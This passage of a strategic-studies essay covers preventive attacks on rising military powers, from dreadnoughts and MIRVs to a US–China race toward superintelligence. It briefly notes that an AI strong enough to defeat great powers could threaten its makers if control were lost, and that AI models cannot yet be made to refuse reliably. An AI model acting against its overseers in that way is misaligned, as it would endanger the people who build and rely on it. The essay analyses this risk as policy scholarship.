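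Obsolescence hurts a leader because it erases a lead built up over decades and makes both sides start again from near zero. How fast each side can build then matters more than what it already has. Suppose a leading navy has 40 battleships and its rival has 15, and a new type makes all of them useless. The leader can build three new ships a year and the rival two. The table shows how many new ships each would have, listing the leader's number first.

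| Who starts building | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader, a year early | 3 to 0 | 6 to 2 | 9 to 4 | 12 to 6 |
| The rival, a year early | 0 to 2 | 3 to 4 | 6 to 6 | 9 to 8 |

The leader keeps an advantage of almost 2.7 to 1 if nobody builds the new type, but the advantage eventually drops toward 1.5 to 1 if anybody does. By starting first, however, the leader avoids two years of being behind.

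Britain's actual lead held up fairly well. When war broke out in 1914, it had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (a faster type with thinner armor) to Germany's 17, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Bönker's larger totals, which include ships under construction, give almost the same ratio. But Britain had to pay for a new fleet to keep that lead during its naval race with Germany.

Critics at the time and since have blamed Fisher, the admiral behind *Dreadnought*, for throwing away Britain's advantage in older battleships. His defenders reply that other countries were about to build such ships anyway. The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had publicized the idea in 1903, and the Admiralty had learned of American, Italian and Japanese plans. The US Congress approved two such ships in March 1905, months before work on *Dreadnought* began.

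This shows that the new type was coming, but not that Britain had to hurry. The American ships were not ready until early 1910. British yards finished *Dreadnought* in little more than a year, partly by using guns and turrets meant for other ships. A navy that can build this fast risks less by going second. In 1859 France launched the first ocean-going armored warship, *Gloire*, and Britain answered a year later with the larger *Warrior*. Fisher might have waited in the same way and kept the full value of the old fleet for a few more years. The known plans were American, Italian and Japanese, not German, though Germany would have had good reason to copy whoever went first.

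Britain would therefore have been better off if nobody had built an all-big-gun battleship. But it probably did better by building one first than by letting others do so, since it never fell behind in the new type. If Britain could have caught up quickly, that gain was smaller than Fisher's defenders suggest.

### How fast do rivals catch up?

Germany completed its first dreadnought in 1909, less than three years after Britain. The National Interest notes that by 1910 even Brazil had more powerful ships than the original *Dreadnought*. Brazil bought them from British shipyards, so it had not needed to learn how to build them.

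Many scholars have expected rising states to catch up easily in this way. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* describes their idea of an "advantage of backwardness", in which latecomers save money by using research the leader has already paid for. China-US Focus applies the idea to China, which could copy American technology and produce new equipment faster and in larger quantities than the United States. The same article warns that a backward state can also fail to leap ahead, so it treats backwardness as an opportunity rather than an advantage in itself.

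Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves time or money. They contrast Germany, which could build a match for *Dreadnought*, with China, which was struggling to build fighters as good as the American ones. The political scientist Robert Farley objected to the comparison. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), a reply to Farley, explains that *Dreadnought* put existing technologies to new use, whereas the American F-22 stealth fighter was not that kind of innovation. If Farley is right, the contrast may reflect differences between the two weapons more than differences between the two eras.

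*The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space* (Burdette, 2025) reports that China had about 200 fighters of the newest generation by 2024, though the United States had four times as many and probably better ones. In the previous generation, American fighters outnumbered Chinese ones 24 to 1 in 2004 but only 1.5 to 1 in 2024. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, so catching up took about twelve years instead of three. A complex weapon seems to give its inventor a longer but still temporary lead.

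A leader can also keep advancing while others catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) shows how, using a model of the cost of training AI systems. Training a program to recognize images at a given level of accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Falling costs let more people reach the old level, but they also let the biggest spenders reach a higher one. The leaders therefore stay ahead unless performance nears a ceiling, where extra spending brings them little and followers close the gap.

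Many weapons have such a ceiling. Once a warhead is accurate enough to destroy a missile silo, making it more accurate adds little against that target. Latecomers may then catch up, and can even gain more than the inventor if their existing equipment suits the new technology better. Something like this happened when the superpowers put several warheads on each missile.

### Several warheads on one missile

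In 1970 the United States began deploying the Minuteman III, a missile that carried three warheads and could send each to a different target. Engineers call such warheads *multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles*, or MIRVs. American planners wanted MIRVs in order to get through Soviet missile defenses and cover more targets without building more missiles. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973 and began deploying it in the mid-1970s. Soviet missiles were larger, so they could carry more warheads, up to ten on the largest, which NATO called the SS-18.

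A missile in a silo is a poor target for an attacker whose missiles carry only one warhead each. To be reasonably sure of destroying a silo, the attacker might aim two warheads at it, using up two missiles to destroy one. The table shows how this changes for an attack on 1,000 silos.

| Warheads on each attacking missile | Missiles needed | Silos that each missile can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | Half of one |
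| 2 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 667 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 5 |

Suppose two states have 1,000 missiles each, and every warhead has a 70% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. Two warheads then destroy a silo 91% of the time, if their chances are independent. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that aims two warheads at each silo can target only 500 silos. It uses up all its missiles and leaves the other side with about 545. With ten warheads per missile, it can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles, which leaves it with 800 and the other side with about 90. The extra warheads create a large first-strike advantage, even though the number of missiles is the same in both cases.

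The extra warheads also made the missiles that carried them more tempting targets. An attacker that uses two warheads on a silo destroys one warhead if the silo holds an older missile, but three if it holds a Minuteman III. The United States had therefore given the Soviet Union slightly more reason to aim at its silos even before the Soviets copied the idea.

In the 1970s the United States had 1,054 missile silos, and 211 fully loaded Soviet SS-18s were enough to aim two warheads at each. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 SS-18s. American silos had been in less danger when Soviet missiles carried one warhead each, although better Soviet accuracy also contributed to the increased danger.

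The United States did not lose its ability to retaliate, because most of its missile warheads were on submarines. But its leaders spent years looking for a way to protect its land-based missiles, and some regretted deploying MIRVs, which had helped make those missiles vulnerable. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the first MIRVs went into service, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about their consequences. In 1983 a presidential commission recommended developing a small missile with a single warhead. The United States never deployed that missile, but by 2014 it had reduced each Minuteman III to one warhead.

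American silos would have been safer if neither side had deployed MIRVs. If the United States alone had held back, Soviet MIRVs would have threatened those silos just as much, since American MIRVs did not protect them, and the United States would have had fewer warheads on its submarines to retaliate with. The case for deploying MIRVs was therefore stronger for submarine missiles than for those in silos.

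It is hard to say whether the Soviet Union would have gone ahead alone. It had tested a cluster of three warheads in 1968, but could not aim them at widely separated targets. In arms talks in 1970, each government proposed a ban that suited itself. The American version would have required inspections on the ground and stopped flight tests of separately aimed warheads, which only the United States had begun. The Soviet version would have banned production and deployment but allowed tests. The two governments agreed on neither. A 1972 agreement limited the number of missile launchers but not warheads, so adding warheads became an obvious way to expand an arsenal.

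### When better forces depend on fragile systems

Some advances make a force stronger only as long as a particular system keeps working. Schneider (2016), in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, calls this the *capability/vulnerability paradox*. Networks and satellites help forces fight better, but also give an enemy more reason to strike those systems first. One of Schneider's examples is the SA-3, a Cold War anti-aircraft missile. Its advertised chance of hitting a target is 50% with the original radar and 72 to 99% with a digital upgrade. The new radar can also receive targets from headquarters. But an enemy could get into the system through that link, the software or the computer parts, and operators who rely on automated displays may lose the skill to notice a deception.

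Schneider distinguishes forces that digital technology *enables* from those that *depend* on it. An enabled force can fall back on older methods if its networks fail, but a dependent force has given those methods up. Dependence gives both sides a reason to strike first. A weaker enemy may think it can win only by disabling the networks, and the stronger state may want to destroy the enemy's means of doing so before the enemy can use them. Schneider compares this to modern navies' dependence on oil, which made them faster but left them needing a steady supply. An American oil embargo was an important factor in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941.

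A hypothetical example shows why older methods matter. A force has a strength of 60, and its enemy has 50. A new network raises the force's strength to 100, but the troops stop practicing without it, so a failure would leave them at 30. If a surprise attack on the network has a 40% chance of success, the force's average strength under such an attack is still 72, above the original 60. But by attacking the network, the enemy now has a 40% chance of facing a weaker force, up from zero. If the troops had kept up their old skills, a failure would only have returned them to 60, and the enemy would have had much less reason to attack.

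In a 2019 article, Schneider extends the argument to military revolutions in general. The danger comes from both how much a force depends on the new capability and how easily adversaries can exploit its weak points. More centralized systems and more reliance on data increase both the dependence and the vulnerability.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine began much as Schneider would expect. An hour before it, Russian government hackers attacked Viasat, an American satellite company whose services the Ukrainian military used for command and control. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) describes an immediate and significant loss of communication. But Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* quotes an official who played down the effect. Bateman (2022) also concludes, in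 *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, that Russian cyber operations had little military impact overall, partly because Ukraine and its partners defended themselves well. Russia evidently saw a reason to strike the network first, but gained less from doing so than Schneider's theory might suggest.

Four years later, Russian forces lost a system they relied on, though nobody had attacked it. They had been using smuggled terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, to transmit drone video and later to guide drones to targets. In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX shut off every terminal in Ukraine that was not on an approved list.

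Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, estimates that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40% less effective, and that Russia will need at least three to five years to find an adequate replacement for Starlink. The Star's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) cited reports of fewer Russian assaults, though it was too early to be sure of the effect. But the army still had radios and fiber-optic cables. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected inefficiency rather than a collapse of command. Russia was probably no worse off than if it had never had Starlink, because its troops had kept their older methods.

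**American satellites in a war over Taiwan.** The United States relies on satellites far more than Russia does. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Space Infrastructure* warns that as the United States and China come to depend on satellites, the temptation to strike the other's first could start a war neither wants. Burdette tests this fear by asking what American forces would have to do to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and how well they could do it with damaged satellites or without any.

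American forces' most important task would be to sink the ships carrying Chinese troops. Satellites would help find the ships, but they would have to load at known ports, cross a narrow strait and unload at one of about a dozen suitable beaches. Submarines can find and attack ships by themselves, and Taiwanese troops could report what they saw. Even if China destroyed half of the American imaging satellites, the rest would still pass over regularly. American forces might run out of long-range missiles before they ran out of targets.

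They would need satellites most for hunting mobile missile launchers in mainland China. Burdette thinks they could defend Taiwan without hunting these launchers, and that the hunt might fail anyway. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States had no confirmed kills of Iraqi Scud launchers.

The satellites are also becoming harder to disable. *Why the United States Should Not Fear a Space Pearl Harbor* (Burdette, 2025) estimates that seriously weakening Starlink, which then had about 7,600 satellites, would probably take at least hundreds of strikes over several months. By April 2026, Starlink had 10,243 satellites (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026). A small satellite can cost a few million dollars or less, while a missile to destroy one costs China at least $5 million to $11 million. Jervis asks how much each side must spend to offset the other, and by that measure the advantage is moving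 toward defense. GPS remains a weaker point because it has few commercial backups and the military's alternatives are less precise.

These findings fit Schneider's more recent *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026). Schneider acknowledges that scholars who study past cyber operations find little evidence that they lead to escalation. Whether they do may depend partly on the structure of the network. An enemy has a strong reason to attack a single center that processes all the information, but much less reason to attack one satellite among thousands. Schneider considers the most dangerous attacks to be those that make leaders distrust their own data, which extra satellites would not necessarily prevent.

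The United States would clearly have made a mistake by holding back while China put up military satellites. China reportedly has access to more than 500 reconnaissance satellites, which could help its missiles find American ships, and the United States would have had nothing comparable. It is less clear whether the United States is better off than it would be if no country had military satellites. American forces would then have more trouble fighting so far from home, but China would also have more trouble finding them. For decades the United States gained much more from satellites than China did, so it was better off with them. But its advantage is shrinking, as the number of Chinese satellites has grown by more than 550% since 2015. A world without military satellites may eventually suit the United States better, although China would fight close to its own coast and could use more aircraft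 and ground radars instead.

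## What can the holder do to avoid provoking an attack?

A state that decides an advance is worth having can still try to make an attack less likely. The argument that rivals will attack depends on all its premises, so the holder can work on whichever is easiest to change. It might credibly promise restraint, leave rivals able to retaliate, make its program too hard to destroy, or hide the program until it is finished. Some of these measures conflict with one another.

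### What makes a promise of restraint believable?

A believable promise of restraint would remove the third premise, the commitment problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a promise if it developed AI far more powerful than any other country's. They define restraint as deciding not to threaten another state's survival even if AI made that easy. They doubt that AI will give any state that much power, but rivals may fear that it will. Most of their reasoning applies to any weapon that could disarm others.

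A bare promise costs nothing, so a government planning conquest would make it too. Governments can try to be more convincing with a *costly signal*, an action that would be expensive for them in some way. Patell and Guest use four kinds distinguished by the political scientist Kai Quek:

- **Tying hands** means arranging to pay a price later if the state breaks its word. A president who publicly promises to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example, puts the country's reputation at stake.
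- **Sunk costs** are costs that the state pays now, whatever it does later, such as the expense of mobilizing troops.
- **Installment costs** are costs that the state will pay later, whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a base abroad.
- **Reducible costs** are costs that the state pays now but can recover by behaving in a certain way. It might leave something valuable with a third party that returns it only if the state keeps its promise.

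Their appendix compares these signals in a simple game. State A will get a disarming weapon unless state B attacks first. A's government may be restrained, with no wish to use the weapon, or aggressive, and B cannot tell which. Suppose, using invented figures, that each side would lose 20 in a preventive war. If A gets the weapon and uses it, B loses 100 and an aggressive A gains 60. If A gets the weapon but doesn't use it, neither side gains or loses. B therefore attacks if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that A will use the weapon.

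Now suppose A sends a signal that lowers its own payoff by 70. The table shows how an aggressive government would fare if B did not attack.

| Signal | When A pays the 70 | Result if A uses the weapon | Result if A holds back | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 60 | 0 | Uses it |
| Tying hands | Later, if it uses the weapon | −10 | 0 | Holds back |
| Sunk cost | Now | −10 | −70 | Uses it |
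| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | −10 | −70 | Uses it |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the 70 back if it holds back | −10 | 0 | Holds back |

Sunk and installment costs fail because they make both choices worse by the same amount. A's willingness to bear them also doesn't reassure B about A's intentions. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid a war in which it would lose 20. An aggressive one would accept a loss of up to 80, because avoiding the war also lets it use the weapon.

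Tying hands and reducible costs work in this example, but only if the penalty for using the weapon is at least as large as the gain. If the penalty were 40 instead of 70, an aggressive A would use the weapon and still be 20 better off.

### Why power makes promises harder to keep

Patell and Guest identify two problems that a disarming weapon makes worse. The *power shift problem* is that the gains from breaking a promise grow with the holder's power. If an aggressive A would gain 150 instead of 60, a penalty of 70 no longer restrains it. The penalty may also shrink. Other governments can do little to punish a state they can no longer resist, and voters may forgive a president who breaks a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefits. A deposit that seems very large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

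The *type shift problem* is that a state's intentions can change once it has the power. (Game theorists use "type" to mean a state's characteristics that others cannot observe, such as its aims.) Even leaders who stay in office may want more as more becomes possible. In the example, B might trust A's present government completely and still attack if it believed there was more than a 20% chance that A's later leaders would use the weapon despite the penalty.

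Patell and Guest suggest several modest measures that the United States could take soon. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, loosen the secrecy around weapons developed with AI, and write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Congress could also demand more say over first strikes and covert action, but such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. Autonomous weapons might finish an attack in a day without any troops, and that definition would not cover it.

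None of these measures would be enough alone, but Patell and Guest think several together might be. Regular diplomacy would help with the type shift problem, because a rival that talks to the holder's government every few months can look for signs that the government's aims are changing.

### Deposits and weapons that cannot attack first

Patell and Guest suggest using computer chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. Because the United States could use the chips while they stayed abroad, no one would have to decide when to return them. But a state able to overrun its rival might also be able to take its chips back by force. To prevent the host from destroying them first, it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

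A state could also build a mechanism that would cut the power to its own military data centers, or disable other important systems, if it struck first. But an enemy might try to trigger the mechanism with false evidence that the state had attacked.

*Foreclosure guarantees* go further by removing the holder's option of attacking, instead of making it less attractive. One version is the *active shield*, described by the American engineer Eric Drexler in the 1980s, a weapon that stays locked until an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to be sure that the lock was real and that the holder had no large stock of unlocked weapons. The lock would also have to be hard to fool, because the holder might fake an attack on itself to release the weapon, and an enemy might disguise a real attack to keep it locked. A simpler limit, such as a missile that shuts down when it crosses a certain border, would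 be easier to check because it depends only on the missile's location.

AI systems that refused to help with conquest would be another foreclosure guarantee. Developers cannot yet make AI models refuse reliably, and rivals would need to know that the systems they could see had this limit and that there were no secret ones without it. Even a system that kept to its limits might help invent an ordinary weapon or design a successor without those limits. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept these more drastic measures today, and they do not claim that it should.

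### How rivals' doubts help the holder

Restraint is much easier to demonstrate when rivals are unsure what the holder is about to achieve. They may doubt that a disarming weapon is possible, that the holder is close to having one, or that it would use the weapon against them. In the example, suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that the weapon is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that A will get it. B then attacks only if it thinks A would be more than 80% likely to use the weapon. If B were sure that A was about to get it, the threshold would be 20%.

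Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually. In that case, the holder's promise has to last only until they do.

These doubts are likely to fade as the weapon gets closer, so a holder that waits until rivals are alarmed may have waited too long. But conspicuously promising restraint early on may convince rivals that there is something to fear. Suppose B puts the chance that the weapon is possible at 50%, the chance that A will then get it at 50%, and the chance that A would use it at 70%. The overall danger is 17.5%, so B does not attack. A's campaign of reassurance then lowers the chance that A would use the weapon to 50%, but raises each of the other two chances to 70%. The overall danger is now 24.5%, and B attacks.

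Patell and Guest recognize this risk in their suggestions about secret weapons programs, but they think the benefits of reassurance probably outweigh it, because a change in oversight is only weak evidence that a decisive weapon is coming. That seems right for routine measures but is less clear for something as unusual as sending much of a country's computing power abroad.

### Leaving rivals able to strike back

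The holder can leave its rivals with a second-strike capability instead of asking them to trust a promise, which makes the first premise false. The superpowers did this when they limited missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The type shift problem also becomes less serious, because a rival that can retaliate can rely on its own forces and does not need to know who will govern the holder in ten years.

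The holder can keep its advance and avoid only the few uses that would threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, such as tracking submarines or defending its entire territory against missiles. But an advance in AI or sensors could improve submarine tracking even if nobody intended it to. Avoiding these uses also does little for rivals that have no second-strike capability to preserve.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller adds that a state's vulnerability reassures its rivals only if they believe they could hurt it badly enough to restrain it. Nuclear weapons may be special here because even a few can do so much damage.

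Fearon, who also contributed to the collection, thinks that nuclear powers could probably preserve their ability to retaliate even against a country with much better AI. They could use decoys, move their launchers unpredictably, or keep important systems off computer networks. If that country's missile defense became nearly perfect, they might smuggle bombs into it in advance or release underwater drones near its ports. This suggests that a holder should be wary of even very good missile defense, because its rivals might still be able to retaliate, but by means that are harder to monitor and more prone to accidents.

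### Making the technology look defensive

The holder can also try to convince rivals that its advance does not threaten them by developing it in a visibly defensive form. States sometimes choose to make the threatening and peaceful uses of a technology look different. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe how the superpowers at first deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened underground silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack. Their space agencies kept large liquid-fueled rockets above ground, so anyone with a satellite could tell the two apart.

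Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to blur such differences. An uncrewed cargo ship could carry missiles and look like any other cargo ship, and a software change could turn a company's delivery drones into military ones. Inspectors would have to look closely at a system's software and data to check what it was for, which might expose military and commercial secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to set common standards for weapons that use AI. The standards might require these weapons to run on different hardware from civilian systems or to carry a technical marker that others could detect. Companies might join to keep their access to government contracts and large markets.

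Clearly marking military AI would help rivals tell it from civilian AI, but not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It could calm rivals by giving them fewer things to worry about, but a holder with hundreds of marked attack drones would be as frightening as before. Even visibly defensive weapons may not reassure rivals, as the history of missile defense shows.

### Sharing the advance

If the holder shares the technology with its rivals, it can't use it to disarm them as easily, and they have less reason to attack before the technology is ready. But sharing can be hard to arrange, as the failure of the Baruch Plan showed.

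The holder can share either the technology itself or what it produces. Once rivals have the designs for a new system, they can keep them whatever the holder's later leaders decide, but they may also use the designs to overtake or attack the holder. If the holder shares only products, such as new medicines or access to its computers, it can cut off a rival that turns hostile. It could also cut off a rival that had done nothing wrong, so sharing only products gives rivals less protection. Mueller thinks rewards tend to work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, which is an argument for sharing products.

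In a multipolar world, the holder also has to decide whom to share with. Mueller suggests that even a joint project that left China out might reassure Beijing, if Chinese leaders expected America's partners to restrain Washington. Chinese leaders might equally see the project as a coalition against them. Sharing with everyone avoids that problem but puts the technology in more hands. Fearon is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction than that it will let one great power disarm another.

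### Surviving the attack

The fourth premise is that acting now would hurt rivals less than waiting. The holder can make it false by building a program that an attack would barely delay. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend this for the United States. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a very wide range of tasks at least as well as people.) They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and find ways to counter new weapons that rivals may build with AI. They present this as a way to avoid disaster however the AI race goes and to keep future leaders' options open, not as a way to win the race or slow it down.

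According to Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, a state can make attacks less effective by intercepting attackers, hiding or hardening its facilities, keeping spares, and not depending on any single site. In the earlier example of a strike that only delays a weapon, the attack was worthwhile only if the delay lasted at least four periods. If spare facilities cut the delay to two periods, a rational rival will not attack.

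Attacks are harder to discourage when the rival loses little by trying them. If attempting sabotage lowers the rival's payoff by 0.1 but has a one in five chance of delaying the weapon by two periods, each worth 0.3 to the rival, the average gain is 0.12. The gain exceeds the loss, so the rival has reason to try. The holder can threaten to retaliate, but that will not deter a saboteur who expects to stay anonymous. Mueller therefore considers the ability to trace attacks valuable under almost any strategy.

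Protection also has to cover many targets, including laboratories, chip factories, power lines, software and people. The holder pays for most of it in advance, and it may slow the work. Private companies own most American AI facilities and may not want to spend the money. Still, spare power lines and better computer security make the holder safer without making rivals much less safe.

But protection can conflict with reassurance. Some strategists have proposed deliberately leaving AI facilities open to attack, so that rivals know they could stop a bid for dominance. As Mueller points out, a state cannot maximize both protection and vulnerability. The holder could compromise by protecting the program while leaving rivals' nuclear forces able to retaliate. If it does not preserve that ability, rivals that see it strengthening its defenses may attack before it finishes, a danger similar to the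 one Athens faced while its wall was still low.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes an approach called Resilient Equilibrium, which combines several of these measures. It is an alternative to plans in which the great powers threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs and would show restraint in using new abilities. Each would also watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most important, the United States would make its AI industry and the rest of society resilient. Mazarr's model is the nuclear peace of the Cold War, which he attributes to each side's guaranteed ability to retaliate.

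The combination makes sense because no part has to work perfectly. If the promises fail, for example, an attack would still achieve little. But even if the holder promises not to attack a rival's program, the rival still doesn't know what the holder will do with its own finished weapon, so much depends on whether the rival can keep up. Mazarr expects it can, because AI should improve in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. He accepts that this could change if either side came to believe there was a single threshold beyond which it would face defeat.

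### Secrecy or openness?

Secrecy can keep the second premise from holding, since rivals will not attack a program they do not know about. It can shorten the window of vulnerability or even close it, as it largely did for the wartime atomic bomb. But a large AI project is difficult to keep secret. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites a finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated government hackers.

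Partial secrecy may be worse than none, because discovery alarms rivals more than an open program would. Suppose B sees a 15% chance that A's government is aggressive, and thinks an aggressive government would hide its program 80% of the time and a restrained one 40% of the time. If B discovers a hidden program, it should raise its estimate to about 26%. In the earlier example, B attacks if the danger is above 20%, so this discovery would provoke an attack. A restrained government may hide its program for good reasons, such as fear of thieves or saboteurs, but B cannot know that these are its reasons.

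By being open, the holder can show the limits of what it has, but it can also show rivals how to copy the technology and where to strike. In her chapter of the same collection, Sarah Kreps suggests that governments and companies disclose test results and the amount of computing they use but keep their designs private. Rivals could then follow the general pace of progress without learning how to build the system or where to attack it.

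Rivals may distrust openness or offers of limits. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes 2024 talks in Switzerland where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and complained about export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

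In the spring of 2026, Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed American and Chinese officials. They responded by exploring an emergency channel for AI. In September the two governments agreed to what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes a former American official, Chris McGuire, who thinks the talks could build some confidence but that relations may not allow much more. A visible advance led to talks in this case. But Mythos could not disarm China, so the episode is weak evidence of how a rival would react to an advance that could.

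### A fast jump or gradual progress?

A holder might hope to get through the window of vulnerability before its rivals can agree on a response, much as Prussia won its wars before other powers intervened. Suppose that slow progress would take eight years, with a 5% chance of attack each year, for a total risk of about 34%. A crash program would take two years but frighten rivals more, raising the chance of attack to 15% a year. Its total risk would be about 28%, slightly lower than that of slow progress. If the crash program raised the yearly chance above about 19%, it would be the riskier choice.

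Kreps argues that a quick transition to advanced AI could be safer because a long period of uncertainty gives governments more time to misjudge one another. But her argument depends on governments being able to see roughly how far others have got, which a secret sprint would prevent. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security, and he expects rapid change to make international crises more likely.

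Gradual progress gives rivals time to adapt. In Powell's model, a shift in power that causes war if it happens all at once may not cause war if it happens in several steps. A slower pace also leaves time for promises and inspections. Some of the hardware that might enforce limits on AI systems could take several years to develop, according to research that Patell and Guest cite, so a two-year sprint could end before the hardware was ready. But rivals can also use the extra time to catch up with the holder or organize against it.

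The holder may not be able to choose its speed, especially if private companies are racing one another or a rival is close behind. It may also misjudge how long the final stage will take. If the crash program takes four years instead of two, and the chance of attack stays at 15% a year, the total risk rises to about 48%, well above that of the slow program.

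## Would a lead in advanced AI provoke a preventive attack?

Much of the recent writing on preventive attack concerns *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every field that matters strategically. Some strategists expect the first country to build ASI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but they disagree about whether rivals would attack to prevent this. Nobody has built ASI, so the arguments rest on theory, analogy and guesses about what governments believe. Most of them concern the United States, which leads in AI, and China, which is close behind.

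### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would not let a rival build superintelligence alone. Mazarr quotes their reasoning that other states' survival would be in danger if the leading state lost control of its AI, and that they would face a vastly more powerful rival if it kept control. Either way, those states would have reason to disable the project before it was finished.

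Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which both superpowers had a second-strike capability. Under MAIM, each country holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides this argument into a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that Chinese threats or attacks will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is to encourage this standoff, because it would make both countries advance slowly and safely. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the standoff too dangerous to encourage.

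Delaney also lists what China might do, from mildest to most extreme. It could launch cyberattacks on data centers or secretly hire American criminals to cut the centers' cables. More drastic steps would be killing leading researchers or firing conventional missiles. The most extreme actions are nuclear attacks, including explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. Some of the disagreement about "attack" arises because writers use the word for different actions on this list.

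Under mutual assured destruction, a state has to act only if the other side attacks, whereas MAIM would require states to watch one another's AI projects constantly and strike any that went too far. Mazarr calls MAIM a "hyperactive" form of the older doctrine, with a relentless danger of attack.

Sabotage might make sense to both the United States and China even if neither was about to build superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) begins with a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose, with invented figures, that each country gains 10 if neither sabotages the other. If only one sabotages, it gains 12 and the other gains 3. If both do, each gains 5. Each country therefore gains more by sabotaging, whether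 the other does (5 rather than 3) or doesn't (12 rather than 10).

Root finds that adding new AI-enabled weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because players who will meet again can usually punish cheating. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers to both countries, such as loss of control. But results like these depend on the payoffs. If retaliation reduced each saboteur's payoff by 4 in the example above, a country that sabotaged alone would get only 8, and both countries would do better to refrain.

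### Can a country win a race to superintelligence?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They borrow two assumptions from people who favor racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their existence and might risk a war to stop it.

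Supporters of an American lead have given rivals reason for concern. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They also cite a US congressional commission that in the same year recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

A state racing to build superintelligence might escape attack in three ways. Its rivals might not realize how much superintelligence matters, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The state might work in secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win the race themselves, but then the race would be close and the state could lose it.

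A rival could try something short of all-out war, such as a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centers and chip factories, hoping to remove the American lead without provoking nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman think having such options could make an attack more likely.

Winning the race to advanced AI might also be a disaster. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of great powers could threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a few people might gain enough power to escape democratic checks.

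Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), however, conclude in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that when the benefits of being first outweigh the perceived risks of hurrying, both countries speed up, even if they would be better off slowing down together.

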